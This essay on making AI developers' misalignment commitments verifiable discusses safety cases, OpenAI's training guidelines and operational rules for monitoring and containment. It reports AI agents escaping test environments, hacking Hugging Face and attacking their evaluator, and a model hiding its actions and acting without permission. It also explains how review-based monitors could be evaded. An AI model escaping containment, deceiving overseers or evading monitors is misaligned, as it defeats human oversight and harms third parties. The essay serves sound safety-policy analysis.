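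The case for waiting to make commitments more specific is strong when a company is considering committing to a numerical measure of alignment, because nobody has a good one. It is much weaker for details such as who must approve a model, by when, and what the company will do if tests show that the model deceives people, because a company can decide these without a theory of alignment.

### Whether better security would be enough

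One could also argue that developers should concentrate on security promises, which they already know how to write, because security serves both aims. Even a perfectly aligned model needs secure storage, since stolen weights lose their safeguards. Security measures also limit what the model itself can do. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during research it relied heavily on security and sandboxing.

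This is a good argument for security, but it doesn't make misalignment commitments unnecessary. Even if nobody can steal a company's weights and its misaligned model can't copy itself, employees will still ask the model to write code, check experiments and summarize safety tests, and it could do any of these badly on purpose.

### What a safety case contains

Developers could make a misalignment commitment more specific by requiring a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends safety cases as one way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. By 2014, three quarters of British military aircraft had one written in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing a safety case's argument (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026).

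An engineer who uses this notation starts with an overall claim, breaks it into smaller claims, explains how these support the overall one, and backs each with data or test results. The diagram is based on risk management, in which engineers identify what could go wrong, reduce the risk, record the risk that remains, and name a person who decides whether to accept it.

A safety case for a misaligned model might look like this invented example, in which a company uses a model to help maintain the software that monitors its training runs.

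| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | For the next three months, the model will not weaken the monitoring of training runs |
| Context | The model can propose changes to the software but can't make them |
| Hazard | It proposes a harmful change that looks harmless |
| Argument | People review every change before it takes effect, they catch nearly all harmful ones, and the company withdraws the model the first time they catch one |
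| Evidence | Records of approvals, and a test in which reviewers caught all 300 harmful changes that colleagues had planted |
| Remaining risk | The head of safety accepts it in writing |

If reviewers catch all 300 planted changes, the company can be about 95% confident that they miss fewer than 1 in 100 changes of that kind. Suppose they miss exactly 1%, and the model makes 20 independent attempts to get a harmful change past them. The chance that at least one gets through is 18%. But if the company withdraws the model as soon as reviewers catch an attempt, the model can succeed only if they miss the first one, so the chance is 1%. Most of the safety in this example comes from the promise to withdraw the model, which the company could write today.

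An obvious weak point in the safety case is that the 1% figure applies to changes like the planted ones, and the model may be better at disguising its work than the colleagues who planted them. The main advantage of setting the argument out this way is that a reviewer could reject the step from planted changes to the model's own and ask for a harder test.

The company might add evidence that the model is not inclined to sabotage its work. Feakins and colleagues mention a result from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The two organizations reported that training models to reason about safety rules before acting reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. If the models that still scheme after such training are also the best at hiding it, the company can't multiply this 1% by the reviewers' 1% to claim a risk of 1 in 10,000.

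### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI has begun to apply this approach to training. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, concerns reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration because it doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

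*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for a Chinese financial news site, gives the fullest account of the procedure. The procedure requires a document covering how OpenAI trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Someone from another team then writes a dissent report, checking the argument for flaws and assessing the risk independently, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the result, and any one of them can veto the training run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. After a serious incident, OpenAI must investigate the cause and publish its findings.

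These rules are considerably more specific than the misalignment clauses in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Anyone with access to the files could check whether a run had a dissent report and whether it paused after an unanswered alert. The guidelines also assign a named person to find fault, which is a sensible precaution when the people who write a safety case want their run to go ahead. But the guidelines don't specify how good the argument has to be. Three leaders with a veto could all approve a weak case, and the procedure would not reveal their mistake.

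OpenAI also calls these practices initial guidelines and expects to change them. The Indian Express notes that they cover only reinforcement learning, not how a model is used inside or outside the company. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that they would be enough but thinks OpenAI would be "miles ahead" of current practice if it fully implemented them.

### What safety engineers object to

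Feakins and colleagues, who study safety-critical systems at the University of York, think AI researchers use the term "safety case" without following enough of the method behind it. AI researchers typically write a safety case after building a model, and argue that the model is safe to release because tests found nothing seriously wrong. An aircraft, by contrast, is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not because it passed its tests. Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to begin before development and continue until the developer retires the system.

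One worry is "paper safety", where a safety case only confirms what a company has already decided. For example, one AI safety case gives evidence that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but no argument for why that evidence is sufficient. This omission is serious for misalignment, where people usually disagree about what a clean test result means.

Feakins and colleagues' own example starts from the claim that a system will not lead to a catastrophe. It considers two hazards, help with weapons of mass destruction and deceptive alignment, and sets out controls for each during development, at deployment and afterward. OpenAI's guidelines, published six months later, address part of this criticism because they apply during training. But Feakins and colleagues also object to separate safety cases for separate stages, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another,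 and the guidelines cover only one stage.

The comparison with aircraft is limited because engineers understand why a wing holds much better than anyone understands which training decisions keep a model from becoming deceptive. A record of good design decisions is therefore strong evidence that a wing will hold, but a similar record for training would be weaker evidence that a model is not deceptive. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods from their field may not transfer to frontier AI, and that the AI industry lacks the standards from which engineers elsewhere derive their safety requirements.

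Another difficulty is that safety engineers don't want safety cases to become fixed standards. They treat a safety case as a document that changes with the system, under regulation that sets goals and leaves the method open. British regulators, for example, ask companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", so a company may stop when further reductions would cost grossly more than they were worth. Deciding when that point has been reached takes judgment, and it is especially hard when the worst outcome is human extinction, since even a tiny probability multiplied by an unlimited harm gives an unlimited risk. A promise to write a safety case can therefore specify what the company must argue and who must review it, but someone will still have to judge whether the risk is low enough.

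### Promising actions instead of dispositions

The other approach is to restate a promise about a model's behavior as an operational requirement, a rule about what people and computers must do around the model. Events in 2026 gave developers a reason to try this. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*. Amodei wrote that the agents attacked targets nobody had given them and tried to break into the system that was evaluating them, Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports. He estimated that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

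OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its new monitoring system running. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left the test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because OpenAI built the system after it knew what had happened, and the agents in the recording could not react to it.

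A second incident was a better test because OpenAI had not seen it before. In September, a model reached the live internet during training. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. Anthropic's earliest comparable incident had gone unnoticed for about three months.

The 15-minute and three-minute figures describe what happened once, though, and OpenAI has not promised to be as fast next time. It could turn them into a commitment by publishing a time limit for its rule on unanswered alerts. It would also have to state how much misbehavior the monitors must catch. Otherwise it could meet the time limit by making the monitors less sensitive, which would leave its team with fewer alerts to answer.

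OpenAI's pauses also have dates and lengths, but the first is the best template for a commitment because it came with a condition for resuming work. On 7 August, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements, as Fiegerman reported in *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards* (2026). Later that month, Axios reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning aimed at deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited both the Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking abilities as signs of growing risk. In September, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models. A two-week pause is easy to verify from company records, but a company could complete one without changing anything.

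OpenAI also canceled the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal (quoted by Mowshowitz) that the model was more deceptive about what it had done and would push ahead without permission. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. If so, OpenAI already compares models on measures of deception and acts on the results. It could promise not to release a model that does worse than its predecessor on those tests. The measure would be imperfect, but readers would know what OpenAI had to do if a model failed.

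### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pre-training, the first main stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

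Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after it trains each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. It may still use the model for safety, security and alignment work during the wait. According to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, the wait is meant to give researchers time to examine a model before the company uses it to build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

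Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts, and that the company decides which research counts as safety work. Both points are fair, but METR's staff inside Anthropic may be able to check the waiting period, because a log of who used a model and for what would show most violations. Projects that serve both safety and other purposes, such as making a model better at following instructions, would be harder to judge.

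A more basic problem is that the rule, as announced, requires Anthropic to wait 14 days but not to reach any particular conclusion in that time. It would be a stronger misalignment commitment if the wait ended only after the company had completed a fixed list of tests and someone had signed off on the results.

The same announcement describes Anthropic's security work more specifically than its alignment work. On security, Anthropic reports finding and fixing more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. It has also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own. On alignment, it is strengthening its training data and the environments in which models practice tasks, and it assesses whether major new algorithms would make models harder to monitor. These alignment steps are sensible, but Mathur gives no figure for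 any of them. More than 100 additional employees are moving to safety projects, but that number covers both security and alignment.

Readers can't tell from the 18,000 figure how serious the problems were or how many remain. Anthropic could produce an equally informative number for alignment by counting the broken training environments it has found and repaired. Amodei wrote in September that incidents at Anthropic had resulted partly from imperfect filtering of such environments. The company has already moved in this direction. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measures, one of which is how well the company oversees the actions of its AI agents.

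Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic had already disclosed, in an October filing for its stock market listing, a delay of more than a month that it said was meant to protect its weights from theft. This fits the pattern in which companies find security easier to describe, but it doesn't prove that alignment was an afterthought, because theft is a natural subject for a list of business risks.

Few of either company's measures are promises about the future, but a developer could turn the others into promises without inventing new techniques. The requirements below are hypothetical, and the time limits are only examples.

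| Aim | Operational requirement | What an auditor would check |
|---|---|---|
| Notice misbehavior in time | A person starts to review every priority alert within 15 minutes, or the run pauses | Times of alerts, reviews and pauses |
| Keep models contained | No frontier model has live internet access during training | Network records and attempts to get out |
| Examine models before relying on them | No model contributes to capabilities research until 14 days have passed and a fixed list of tests is complete | Usage logs and test reports |
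| Respond to deception | The company withdraws a model from internal use when a test shows that it has hidden its actions | Test results and access records |

The rule on internet access is closest to current practice. OpenAI wrote in November that it considers training without live internet access the responsible approach at present, and that it has teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape. An auditor could check compliance with the rule without assessing the models' goals.

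### What operational requirements leave out

A developer could meet all four requirements and still have a misaligned model. The requirements limit what the model can do and how long it can misbehave before someone notices, but they don't show that it would behave well without them. A model that triggers no alerts for three months may have found no opportunity to misbehave that was worth the risk of being caught.

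Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether developers lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. An operational requirement can make a company hold a model back, carry out particular checks on training, or run particular tools on the model's internals, but it can't make those checks or tools informative.

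Monitoring may also become less reliable. According to InfoCom, OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, so it wants the first industry-wide threshold to depend on whether developers can still monitor their models. A company could respond to every alert within 15 minutes, as it had promised, while its monitors missed more and more problems.

Containment is limited in a different way, because models need access to data and tools to be useful. For example, a model can't manage an employee's email unless it can read and send messages. OpenAI relies most on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is least certain of a model's alignment, and expects alignment and other controls to matter more as models gain broader access. Operational requirements are therefore strongest before anyone depends on the model.

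To deal with this, a developer could combine the two approaches by promising to give a model each new kind of access only after outside reviewers accept a safety case that doesn't depend on containment. The developer would then have to argue that the model itself is trustworthy at the point where its trustworthiness starts to matter. Since OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on alignment, a company that made this promise today might have to keep its most capable models contained for a long time.
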